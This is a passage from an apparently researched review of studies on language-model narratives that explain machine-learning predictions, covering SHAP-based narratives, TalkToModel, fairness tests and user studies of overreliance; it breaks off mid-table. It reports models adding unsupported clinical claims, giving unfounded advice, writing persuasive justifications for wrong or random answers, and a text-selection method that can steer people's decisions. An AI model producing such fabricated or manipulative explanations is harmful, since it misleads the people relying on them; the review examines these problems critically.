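Coverage is 0.27/0.30, or 0.90. If the SNOMED numbers counted, it would be 0.27/0.40, or about 0.68. The measure therefore leaves out some of the information that NEURON added to improve its predictions.

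The average coverage of 0.942 is less impressive than it sounds, because ordinary code had already listed the important features for the language model. The narratives averaged only 0.718 on a stricter measure that requires each feature's name, value and direction to be right. Both figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers compared each narrative with freshly estimated SHAP values instead of those in the prompt.

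High coverage is no evidence that the added medical reasons are true. The formula only checks whether a feature is mentioned, so attributing the low oxygen to the wrong disease or reversing the direction of every effect would not change the score.

### Who gave the "human-aligned" scores

The paper's main claim is that the narratives score higher than SHAP on "human-aligned" measures, 0.807 to 0.558. These scores came from an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, not from people. It rated the narratives and a plain text version of the SHAP values from 0 to 1.

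| Measure | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The largest gap is in sensemaking, but its definition includes "constructing an interpretive narrative", so a list of SHAP values could hardly score well. Faithfulness scores barely differ, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.692–0.814 and 0.712–0.811). The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists faithfulness among the measures on which narratives outperform SHAP.

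A separate score for clinical plausibility compares the narrative with curated thresholds, expected directions of risk and guideline-based rules. Agreement scores 1, a neutral mention 0.5 and a contradiction 0, and the average was 0.683. Such rules can catch a misread laboratory value, but they can't establish whether this patient had fluid in the lungs.

The researchers generated the narrative 30 times and turned each version into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature it mentioned. The average similarity over all pairs of lists was 1.000, the maximum. The SHAP values, patient data and retrieved documents stayed the same throughout, so the result shows only that repeated runs named the same features. One version could give fluid in the lungs as the cause and another pneumonia without lowering the score. The confidence intervals for the other measures also describe repeated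 runs on fixed input, so they don't indicate how well NEURON would perform on other patients.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that, despite strict rules and five sources of information, the language model still added claims that nothing in the input supported. Narratives from a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, sometimes described a patient as receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed that neither had been given. The researchers plan an evaluation with clinicians and recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP.

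### Whether context changes the narrative for different groups

A person's sex, age or race can also enter the prompt as context. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* tested whether this matters. The explained models had not used these protected attributes. The 400 unfavourable decisions were refused loans, refused promotions, compulsory remedial classes and rejected law school applications. (The last three kinds were hypothetical.)

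The language models wrote narratives under three conditions, with the protected attributes in the prompt, with the attributes withheld, and with one attribute swapped for another value while the rest of the profile stayed the same. This allows five comparisons:

| Comparison | Possible cause of a difference |
|---|---|
| Two groups, attributes disclosed | Anything |
| Two groups, attributes withheld | Other features, such as work experience |
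| The same people, attributes disclosed and withheld | The disclosure |
| The same people, one attribute swapped | The value of that attribute |
| People with a swapped attribute and people who really have that value | Other features, when the prompt shows the same attribute |

The study found 19 significant differences in faithfulness between social groups, 11 of them with GPT-4o-mini and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Most were related to features other than group membership. For example, GPT-4o-mini's error about one to five years of work experience affected women more often, because 53% of the women in the Saudi employment data had that much experience, compared with 26% of the men. The model therefore got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The pattern was similar for younger and older employees (34% and 67%), and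 relabelling the younger employees as older made no significant difference.

Withholding the attributes didn't solve this problem and sometimes made it worse. Without them, GPT-4o-mini stated 84.2% of women's feature values correctly, down from 95.6%. A few differences were in the opposite direction. For example, in the same data, Mistral Large ranked the features more accurately for women relabelled as men than for actual men (96.2% against 83.0%).

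The study found 34 differences in feature coverage between social groups, half of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the most accurate directions. Claude told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that gender and race had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%.

The disclaimer is true, but the prompt limited narratives to 250 words, so it left less room for other content. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when race was disclosed, compared with 28.0% when it was withheld. There were only three such features, so the difference is between 22 and 42 mentions over 50 narratives. The figure of 34 overstates the variety of the findings, because one disclaimer can count as a mention of race, a mention of gender and a higher share of protected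 attributes.

Some differences in coverage seem harmless. The models tended to mention a university grade average when it was good, and women more often had a good one. The paper describes this as possibly legitimate personalisation.

**Sentiment.** Two narratives can contain the same facts and still leave an applicant with a different impression:

> Your income of $48,000 was your greatest strength, and your debt of $6,000 was the main thing that held your score back.

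> Your income of $48,000 helped most, but not enough, and your debt of $6,000 was a serious problem that damaged your score.

Both texts give the same order, directions and values, so they would score the same for faithfulness. But someone who reads the first might apply again, while someone who reads the second might give up.

The study found six differences in tone. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about remedial classes (0.37 against 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1). Relabelling girls as boys lowered the tone score of their texts to 0.36, and the difference disappeared when the prompt omitted sex. GPT-4o-mini wrote more negatively to older loan applicants when the prompt gave their age as 25. Ministral wrote more negative texts for women's credit profiles even when the prompt labelled them as male, which the researchers could only partly explain.

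These shifts are small. In a text with 20 positive or negative words, a gap of 0.07 is smaller than the effect of changing one word from positive to negative. No applicants read the narratives, so it is unknown whether anyone would notice the shifts.

### The null results

Many comparisons found no significant difference between groups. No language model was significantly less faithful for one group of law school applicants than for another. Claude showed no differences in sentiment between groups, and no model showed any on the law or Saudi employment data. When the attributes were withheld, neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 showed a significant difference between groups on any measure.

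That is encouraging for anyone using a strong model, but each dataset contributed only 100 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences. It also could not compare foreign workers with other loan applicants, because it required at least five people per group and only two of the 100 applicants were not foreign workers. Swapping the label for the other 98 produced no significant change.

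The positive findings need similar caution. The researchers corrected for multiple testing within small batches of related tests, of which there are up to about 800. With a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, as many as 40 batches could contain a significant result even if the groups didn't differ. The real number is probably lower, since many of the tests are conservative. The disclaimers and the errors about work experience are the most credible findings, because several comparisons agree and the cause is visible in the texts. The paper lists the cause of seven other differences as unclear, and some of those may be due to chance.

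### How much context to add

The strongest argument for adding context is that many readers can't understand the table alone. A patient who sees "GGT, +0.20" can't tell whether a GGT of 392.2 is high, and a narrative limited to the table can't help. Readers who aren't given a reason may also invent one that is worse than the language model's.

Averages and ranges provide much of the context a narrative needs, and software can check them. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) gave their language model each patient's SHAP values, the averages for all patients and the cut-offs for high risk. The model can then describe four visits in two months as well above the average of 1.03. Explingo's prompt did not include such averages.

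Two reviewers, a medical student and a graduate student in clinical informatics, checked 100 of these narratives against the patients' records and the SHAP values. Both found 99 free of errors. This is a good result, but the true error rate could still be about 5%. Ahmed and colleagues state that their design keeps the language model from inferring new clinical insights, but they also say it links patients' characteristics to established medical knowledge, so the narratives could still give unsupported reasons.

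Professionals seem to want less added prose. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts gave their highest interpretability ratings to a symptom-level chart combined with a narrative summary. In their 20 comments, they most often said they preferred graphs with text (six comments), followed by concise formats such as bullet points (four).

Other systems add far more context. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted risks and SHAP values as input for guidance on managing individual patients, although a SHAP value doesn't show which treatment would help.

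In a sample from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, useful context led to unsupported advice. Claude told a rejected loan applicant that the requested 48 months was far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. That comparison came from the prompt and gives the applicant a sense of scale that the SHAP value lacks. The prompt also asked what the applicant should do next, and Claude said the most effective step would be to request a loan closer to 18 months. Nobody had run the explained model with a shorter loan, yet the narrative received full marks for faithfulness. A system can keep the comparison and drop the advice, or compute a counterfactual explanation before giving any.

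## Answering follow-up questions about a prediction

The rejected applicant who read that she should request a loan term closer to 18 months would probably want to know whether the model would approve that loan. A dialogue system can find out by changing the loan term in her data, running the explained model again and reporting the result, which a narrative can't do.

Researchers have built such systems in two ways. In the older, template design, a language model only translates the question into a formal command. Ordinary software then computes the answer and inserts the results into a fixed sentence. In the newer, generated design, a language model also writes the answer, so every reply is a short narrative.

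### One question in TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a template system that works with any classifier for tabular data. For example, a nurse could ask it for the three features that matter most to a diabetes model's predictions for people over 35.

1. A small language model called T5 translates the question into the command `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. T5 has learned this from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands, which software generates from 687 hand-written patterns. While T5 writes, the software blocks any continuation that its grammar doesn't allow, so the command always runs.
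2. The software selects the patients over 35.
3. It computes feature attributions for them and ranks the features.
4. A template names the group and lists the top three features.

If the nurse then asks what would happen if "they" were 20 years older, T5 can use an operation that looks up the previous filter, so "they" still means the patients over 35.

In the third step, TalkToModel doesn't rely on a single explanation algorithm. It computes one attribution with SHAP and four with different settings of LIME, then scores each attribution φ by adding noise to the features it ranks highest:

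$$\text{Faith}(\phi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k) \bigr|$$

Here f(x) is the explained model's output for the case and ε<sub>n</sub> is a set of small random changes. The list m<sub>k</sub> has a one for each of the top k features and a zero for the rest, so only the top k change. K is half the number of features, and N is 10,000. If an attribution ranks the influential features first, the changes move the prediction further and the score is higher. TalkToModel normally uses the attribution with the highest score. This checks the attribution's faithfulness to the model, a step that Explingo and the system by He and Martens leave out.

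### Where errors can enter

T5 often turns questions into the wrong command. The largest of the three versions that Slack and colleagues tested produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For questions that required a combination of operations not in the training data, the figures were 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%. An exact match is a strict standard, since two different commands can give the same answer.

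Because the command always runs, a misread question can still get a normal-looking reply. If T5 wrote "less than 35", the nurse would get correct results for the wrong patients. The template repeats the filter in its reply, so she has a chance to notice the mistake.

| Stage | Template design | Generated design |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | The command may answer a different question | The same, or the language model may answer without computing anything |
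| Computing the explanation | The attribution may misdescribe the explained model | The same |
| Wording the answer | A faulty template repeats its fault until someone corrects it | The text may change a value or direction, drop a condition or add an assumption |
| Continuing the conversation | The system may reuse the wrong filter | The same, and a false statement in one answer may carry over into the next |

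### TalkToModel against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard, where users click through tabs of charts and tables. The participants were 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each participant used both interfaces, answering five questions about a diabetes model on each, with "could not determine" as an option.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
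|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct among those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel, down from 159 with the dashboard.

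These are large gains, but participants were asked for facts that both interfaces could display, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. The study therefore measured how well people could find an explanation, not whether they could predict the model's behaviour or make better decisions. With the dashboard, 47.4% of the healthcare workers' mistakes were on two questions about the top features for individual predictions, because answering them required finding the right tab, selecting the patient and ranking the features. TalkToModel built all its replies from templates, so none of the gain came from generated prose.

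### Generated answers in recorded dialogues

Feustel, Rach and colleagues tested the wording more directly in a 2025 workshop paper, *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had questioned a template-based system about a credit or diabetes prediction. For each exchange, they had a language model answer the same question using the same explanation. They identify the model as GPT-4.1 in one section and GPT-4o in another.

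The prompt included the person's data, the prediction, the explanation and any relevant earlier turns, with an instruction to use only this information. There were five exchanges for each of four kinds of explanation: SHAP values, counterfactual explanations, similar past cases, and short texts of domain knowledge, such as an argument about glucose testing.

Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated both answers from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every exchange. For correctness, they judged whether the information was accurate and grounded in the context they were shown. They were told to count anything from outside that context as incorrect, even if plausible.

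| | Experts: template | Experts: generated | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Correctness, SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Correctness, counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
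| Correctness, similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Correctness, domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Both experts and laypeople found the generated answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. The two groups' overall averages for the correctness of generated answers are almost the same (3.82 and 3.79), although Feustel and colleagues see tentative support for their expectation that experts would judge it more harshly. The groups differed more over the templates, which laypeople rated almost a point lower for correctness than experts did. Laypeople may have taken stiff wording for inaccuracy. The abstract states that they found the generated answers more accurate than the templates, but that difference isn't statistically significant.

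The SHAP answers did worst, apparently because of how the prompt described the chart. To help lay users, the original system had flipped the chart's axis so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention instead, for example by treating blue bars as negative. Earlier experiments suggested that language models replace surprising effects with plausible ones. Here the errors came from the usual chart convention, and stating the direction of each effect in words would probably prevent many of them.

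In the counterfactual answers, the language model sometimes added an assumption or left out a condition. Suppose a lender's model would approve an applicant only if she had both a higher income and a shorter loan. An answer that mentioned only the income would wrongly imply that a higher income was enough. The domain-knowledge answers didn't have these problems, probably because the explanation was already in prose and the language model only had to rephrase it.

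The study reports ratings rather than a count of wrong answers, so it doesn't give an error rate. The raters also hardly agreed on correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.02 and the laypeople 0.04, even though the calculation used only the three most consistent raters in each group. The experts' score of 2.35 for SHAP comes from 20 ratings of five answers. Technical faults also hid SHAP charts from some participants, so the researchers collected extra ratings. They concede that some templates were technical and unpolished, so better-written templates might narrow the gap in usefulness.

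### Conversation, generated wording and overreliance

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied what people do with the answers. Their 306 participants from Prolific each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. The recommendation was right for seven applications and wrong for three. Participants worked under one of five conditions:

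- **Control:** the recommendation without an explanation
- **Dashboard:** five kinds of explanation, each behind its own tab
- **Rule-based chat:** the same explanations, with buttons and fixed messages
- **Evaluative chat:** the rule-based chat, plus messages comparing the explanation with the participant's own reasons
- **GPT-4 chat:** typed questions, with GPT-4 selecting the explanations and writing the answers

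The paper reports how often people were correct and how often they agreed with the model. Together, these averages show how many wrong recommendations people accepted. If W is that number and R is the number of right recommendations accepted, then R + W is the number of agreements and R + (3 − W) is the number of correct decisions. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$W = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{correct decisions} + 3}{2}$$

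For the GPT-4 chat, this is (8.9 − 6.3 + 3)/2 = 2.8. The results for all conditions are:

| Condition | Correct decisions (of 10) | Right recommendations accepted (of 7) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.2 | 5.30 | 2.10 |
| Dashboard | 6.5 | 6.05 | 2.55 |
| Rule-based chat | 6.7 | 6.30 | 2.60 |
| Evaluative chat | 6.4 | 5.95 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4 chat | 6.3 | 6.10 | 2.80 |

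Explanations made people accept more recommendations, both correct and wrong, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between conditions. People using the GPT-4 chat accepted nearly every wrong recommendation.

He and colleagues also measured how often people kept a correct first decision when the model disagreed. The average was 57% in the control condition, 29% with the dashboard, 23% with the rule-based chat, 26% with the evaluative chat and 11% with the GPT-4 chat. Each person's figure is based on at most three cases.

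Comparing the dashboard with the rule-based chat is the fairest test of the conversational format, because both gave the same explanations without a language model. The study found no significant difference between them in understanding, trust or reliance, but its abstract claims better understanding and higher trust for the chat, and Feustel and colleagues repeat the claim. All three interfaces without a language model raised one of the three trust scores, how understandable and predictable the system seemed, above the control condition.

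No comparison isolates the effect of the generated wording. The GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard at helping people keep correct decisions, but not significantly worse than the rule-based chat. The two chats also differed in more than wording. People could type anything to GPT-4, and some asked whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy itself. They also opened plots of a feature's general effect less often, 3.6 times on average compared with 13.5 in the rule-based chat, and used SHAP values and counterfactual explanations more. The researchers added the GPT-4 condition as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, and they don't report whether GPT-4's answers matched the computed explanations. A cleaner experiment would keep the rule-based chat's buttons and explanations and have a language model rewrite only its fixed messages.

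People who used the GPT-4 chat also scored significantly lower on the study's objective measure of understanding, which checks the three features they named as most important to their own decision against the SHAP ranking. Someone who understood the model but weighed the application differently would get a low score, so the result is hard to interpret.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Across the conditions with explanations, people who felt they understood the important features better were less likely to keep a correct first decision. The correlation is modest (−0.29), and general trust in technology could partly explain it, since more trusting participants scored higher on both felt understanding and reliance.

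### Keeping the computed values fixed

Newer systems can interpret a question without thousands of training pairs. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an eight-billion-parameter language model receives descriptions of eleven functions, such as one that explains a prediction and one that tests a changed input. The model selects a function, fills in the details from the conversation and writes the answer from the result.

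SimXAI chose the right function for 86% to 96% of questions, depending on the test set. These figures aren't comparable with T5's, which also required every detail of the command to be right. On the two sets used to test SimXAI's answers, 93.6% and 91.5% of answers preserved the computed output and added nothing unsupported. The sets contain 71 questions in total, so about five answers contained errors that a correct template would not make. SimXAI can also classify a question as needing no function and answer it from general knowledge, which leaves no computed output to check the answer against.

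In a study with 30 people, Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's conversational part with SimXAI and left the explanations unchanged. Participants completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with SimXAI. SimXAI changed both how the system interpreted questions and how it worded answers, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, keep the results away from the language model. If a clinician asks what the prediction model predicted for patient 42 and why, the language model requests two functions and writes a sentence announcing what will be retrieved. The hospital's software runs the functions and displays the results in templates. The design is mainly meant to keep patient data inside the hospital, but it also prevents the language model from misreporting the SHAP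 values it requests.

The conversation is poorer because the language model receives the clinician's earlier questions and its own function requests, but not the results. If the clinician asks whether "the second one" is unusually high, the model cannot identify which feature came second. The version for energy-consumption models, described in *Explainability Assistant* (2026), has an option to send the language model summarised results, which would help with such questions but would also let it misreport them.

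Barbu and colleagues compared their assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explanations of a heart disease model. The five participants, all with healthcare backgrounds, didn't clearly prefer either. They found the assistant easier to start with, while the dashboard let them see information about the whole model alongside information about one patient. All three who gave interviews recommended combining the two.

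Both designs depend on people asking the right question, but someone who has misread an explanation may not know there is anything to ask. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) starts from a similar function-calling system to study whether access to the right explanation is enough to correct a misunderstanding.

Templates can cover many follow-up questions. TalkToModel's grammar could express 30 of the 31 typical questions that Slack and colleagues checked, which came from a list based on interviews with designers of AI products. The harder questions are about what a result means, such as whether a value is high, why it would matter or what the applicant should do next. A language model can answer those fluently, but often only from general knowledge. A lender could therefore use a template to answer whether the model would approve an 18-month loan, and show any generated commentary separately beneath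 the answer.

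## How people respond to written explanations, right and wrong

Whether a written explanation seems to help depends a great deal on what researchers measure. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the accuracy figures alone would not have shown how many wrong recommendations people accepted from the GPT-4 chat.

### What a user study can measure

These are the usual measures, with an example of how a study could apply each one to a loan officer:

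| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | She rates the statement "I understand how the model works" |
| Tested understanding | She predicts what the model would decide if the applicant asked for a shorter loan |
| Trust | She rates how much she trusts the prediction |
| Decision accuracy | Researchers count how many of her decisions are right |
| Reliance | Researchers count how many right predictions she accepts and, separately, how many wrong ones |

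One way to test understanding is to measure *simulatability*, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the model does. Ratings are much easier to collect, and the early XAIstories surveys and Explingo's pilot consisted mostly of them.

Reliance needs two figures because accepting a prediction is only good if the prediction is right. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, define *overreliance* as the share of a model's wrong outputs that a person accepts. *Underreliance* is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. If O is overreliance, U is underreliance and p is the share of the model's outputs that are right, a person's accuracy on yes/no decisions is

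$$\text{accuracy} = p\,(1-U) + (1-p)(1-O)$$

Suppose loan officers judge 100 applications with a model that is right about 70 of them. One group sees only the predictions, and another also reads narratives. The numbers are invented:

| | Predictions only | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Right predictions accepted (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 30) | 12 | 24 |
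| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 69 |

The narratives raise trust and lead people to accept seven more correct predictions, but also twelve more wrong ones, so people make five fewer correct decisions overall. Researchers who asked only about trust would conclude that the narratives were a success.

The same change in behaviour would improve decisions if the model were better. If it were right about 90 of the 100 applications, underreliance of 20% and overreliance of 40% would give 78 correct decisions. Lowering underreliance to 10% and raising overreliance to 80%, as the narratives do here, would give 83. The two effects would cancel out if the model were right 80% of the time. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy just by making people accept more of the model's predictions. If it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones, they should accept more of the right ones and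 fewer of the wrong ones.

### Text beside explanation charts

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured perceived understanding and trust using seven published charts, including a SHAP diagram for one patient, a LIME chart about heart attacks and a heatmap of a circuit board. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images, wrote a text for each chart when prompted with the image and a description of the explained model, the data and the reported performance. The texts were therefore based on the output of explanation algorithms, although the language model had to read the values from an image.

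Each text had six parts: the purpose of the model, the type of chart, how to read the chart, what it shows in this instance, an example or analogy, and the practical use. The 128 participants, recruited on Prolific, rated all seven charts twice, once with the texts and once without. Half started with the texts. In the version without texts, participants still saw a description of the use case and the data, and the name of the chart type.

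| Rating (1 to 5) | Chart only | Chart with text | Increase | Increase, first set of ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Both increases in the fourth column are statistically significant but modest, and they vary a lot between people. The median participant's average rating rose by 0.14 on both measures, the equivalent of one extra point on one of the seven charts. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the texts than without them.

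The last column compares people who, up to that point, had seen either only charts or only charts accompanied by text. The increase in understanding is the same, but the increase in trust is no longer distinguishable from zero. This comparison is less precise, and its range of uncertainty (−0.13 to 0.32) includes the full increase of 0.26. People may also have trusted the version with text more because they could compare it with the charts alone. Someone using such a system at work would normally see only one version.

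**The link between understanding and trust.** Truss and colleagues then asked how much of the increase in trust goes together with the increase in understanding, using a method called *mediation analysis*. The texts raised a participant's understanding by 0.351 points on average. For each additional point of understanding that a participant gained, trust rose by 0.682 points. Multiplying the two gives the part of the trust increase that runs through understanding:

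$$0.351 \times 0.682 \approx 0.239$$

The total increase in trust was 0.255, so only 0.016 was left over. People may have trusted the predictions more because they understood the model better, but each person rated both trust and understanding on the same page, and anyone who liked a text would probably have rated both higher. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not establish a cause. They add that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, which would produce the same figures.

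The page times make that illusion a serious possibility. The text about the circuit board has about 200 words, which would take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter the ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds on the page without the text, so at least half of the participants almost certainly did not read it in full. Yet perceived understanding increased more for this chart (by 0.53) than for any of the other six. A quick look at what the colours mean may have been enough to help, but the study did not test whether people could read the chart correctly afterwards.

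In an earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, the median time per page rose from 21 to 41 seconds. The increases in understanding (0.43) and trust (0.30) were slightly larger in that run, so the effect doesn't depend on people skimming. Truss and colleagues report the difference in times but don't explain it.

The researchers checked the texts before using them. They compared several prompts against explanations written by experts, and chose GPT-5.6 Sol from six language models because it made the fewest errors against an answer key. LLM judges did part of this grading, and two of the researchers read the texts. But the paper gives no error rate for the seven texts that participants saw. None of those texts was deliberately faulty, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have noticed a mistake.

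Some of the texts gave readers a reason for trust unrelated to the chart. The circuit board text, for example, mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Three of the seven texts contained performance figures, not all of them favourable. Excluding those texts reduces the increases only slightly, to 0.33 and 0.22.

Two gaps limit what designers can conclude from the experiment. The bare charts came with no instructions for reading them, so a fixed caption written by a person might have worked as well as GPT-5.6 Sol's text. Participants also made no decisions, so we don't know whether they placed the extra trust in correct predictions. For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

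### All the reasons or a selection

Li and colleagues measured participants' decisions. Participants predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For each case, they received a recommendation from a random forest, which was right 76% of the time about income and 62% of the time about reoffending.

GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of each feature, based on the person's profile and the recommendation. For example, it wrote that a felony charge makes reoffending more likely because felonies go with more severe criminal behaviour. GPT-4 had no output from an explanation algorithm to work from, so its analyses consist entirely of claims that would count as assumptions in a narrative. Li and colleagues openly describe the texts as GPT-4's own justification of the recommendation. They also told GPT-4 in the prompt that the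 study was aimed at "enhancing human trust in AI system advice".

In the first experiment, 284 people judged 15 cases each. Some saw only the recommendation, some saw the analyses of all seven or eight features at once, and others saw the analyses one at a time in random order. Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly between these conditions in either task. With 40 to 61 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it showed no sign of a large benefit.

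**How the selection works.** For the second experiment, Li and colleagues built a system that chooses which analyses to show:

1. It estimates what the participant would have decided alone, using a model trained on other people's independent judgements.
2. It combines this estimate with the random forest's recommendation into a *target decision*, which tends to be more accurate than either.
3. It predicts how each available analysis would change the participant's decision. The data for this came from the people in the first experiment who had received the analyses one at a time.
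4. It shows the analysis that moves the participant most towards the target, taking into account the analyses it could show later, and stops when none is expected to help.

The immediate value of an analysis r is

$$\text{value}(r) = \log \frac{P(\text{target decision after reading } r)}{P(\text{target decision before reading } r)}$$

An analysis that would raise the chance of the target decision from 0.40 to 0.60 has a value of log 1.5, or about 0.41. An analysis that would lower that chance has a negative value.

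Selection significantly reduced overreliance in both tasks compared with no analysis, all analyses at once, random order, and an order based on LIME scores. It also improved accuracy, except that it did not significantly beat showing all analyses at once in the income task or showing no analysis in the reoffending task. The comparison with no analysis matters most to someone deciding whether to add text. Underreliance barely changed in either task.

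People also read less. In the income task, the system showed about three analyses per case, while participants in the random-order condition read almost five. When a further experiment gave everyone about the same number of analyses, selection still led to more accurate decisions than random or LIME order, so the choice of content mattered, not just the amount of text.

Only the LIME condition used an explanation algorithm, and only to decide which feature came first. GPT-4 wrote its analyses without the LIME scores and could contradict their direction. The result doesn't show how people would do with a faithful narrative written from those scores.

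When the target decision agreed with the recommendation on income, 64% of the analyses the system selected supported the recommendation, compared with 11% when the target disagreed. For reoffending, the figures were 69% and 15%. In effect, the system selected analyses to make a case for or against each recommendation. Participants probably decided better because the selection gave them a second, more accurate opinion, not because they had learned how the random forest worked. A plain warning that a recommendation looked doubtful might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

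The effect was strong enough that participants accepted wrong recommendations about reoffending less often than people who hadn't seen any recommendation would have reached the same answer by chance. Li and colleagues call their method a double-edged sword, because anyone who controls the target can push people towards a different decision, such as harsher treatment of a particular group.

A narrative based on SHAP values could be manipulated in the same way without containing a false statement. Suppose income and job history raised an applicant's score while debt and age lowered it. A text that mentions only debt and age can be faithful to the SHAP table and still steer the loan officer towards refusal, and only a check for completeness would catch the omission.

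### Explanations with nothing behind them

A *placebic explanation* has the form of an explanation but carries no information about the case. An example is "The model refused this loan because its calculation led to a refusal." *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations affected trust about as much as real ones did. The 2023 paper itself studies more elaborate texts it calls *bogus explanations*, which sound plausible and specific but have no connection to how the model works.

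Participants listened to short clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The researchers had generated these predictions without an AI, so that exactly half were right and about half contradicted the participant.

Half of the 80 participants also received an explanation for each prediction. To produce each one, the researchers picked a random line from the lyrics and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a line suggested "determination and perseverance in the face of adversity" and that the song would therefore win.

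The explanations did not make people more likely to change their answers when the AI disagreed with them. The groups with and without explanations both switched in about 8% of these cases. Ten people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven who had explanations. The group with explanations still gave the AI higher trust scores, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2.

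None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The study is too small to show that people say they trust an explained system while ignoring its advice. People may also have stuck to their answers because they had committed to them before seeing the AI's predictions.

Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, ten called them plausible to some degree. Another five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to predict well, and two found them implausible. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, and nobody pointed this out, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

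The prompt that Spillner and colleagues used contains a prediction, the input and the part of the input that supposedly mattered most. A prompt for a narrative has the same structure, although their study did not use an explanation algorithm. ChatGPT turned a random choice into a coherent story, and a language model would turn a meaningless attribution table into a narrative in the same way. The readers who commented mostly accepted ChatGPT's story as a reasonable basis for a prediction.

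### Arguments for wrong answers

Larger experiments have tested how people respond when a language model's explanation supports a false answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes/no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

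ChatGPT wrote the explanations when the researchers asked it why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The texts argue for the answer and don't describe how a model arrived at it, and no explanation algorithm was involved. The last column of the table follows from the other two, because Theta was right half the time:

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
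|---|---|---|---|
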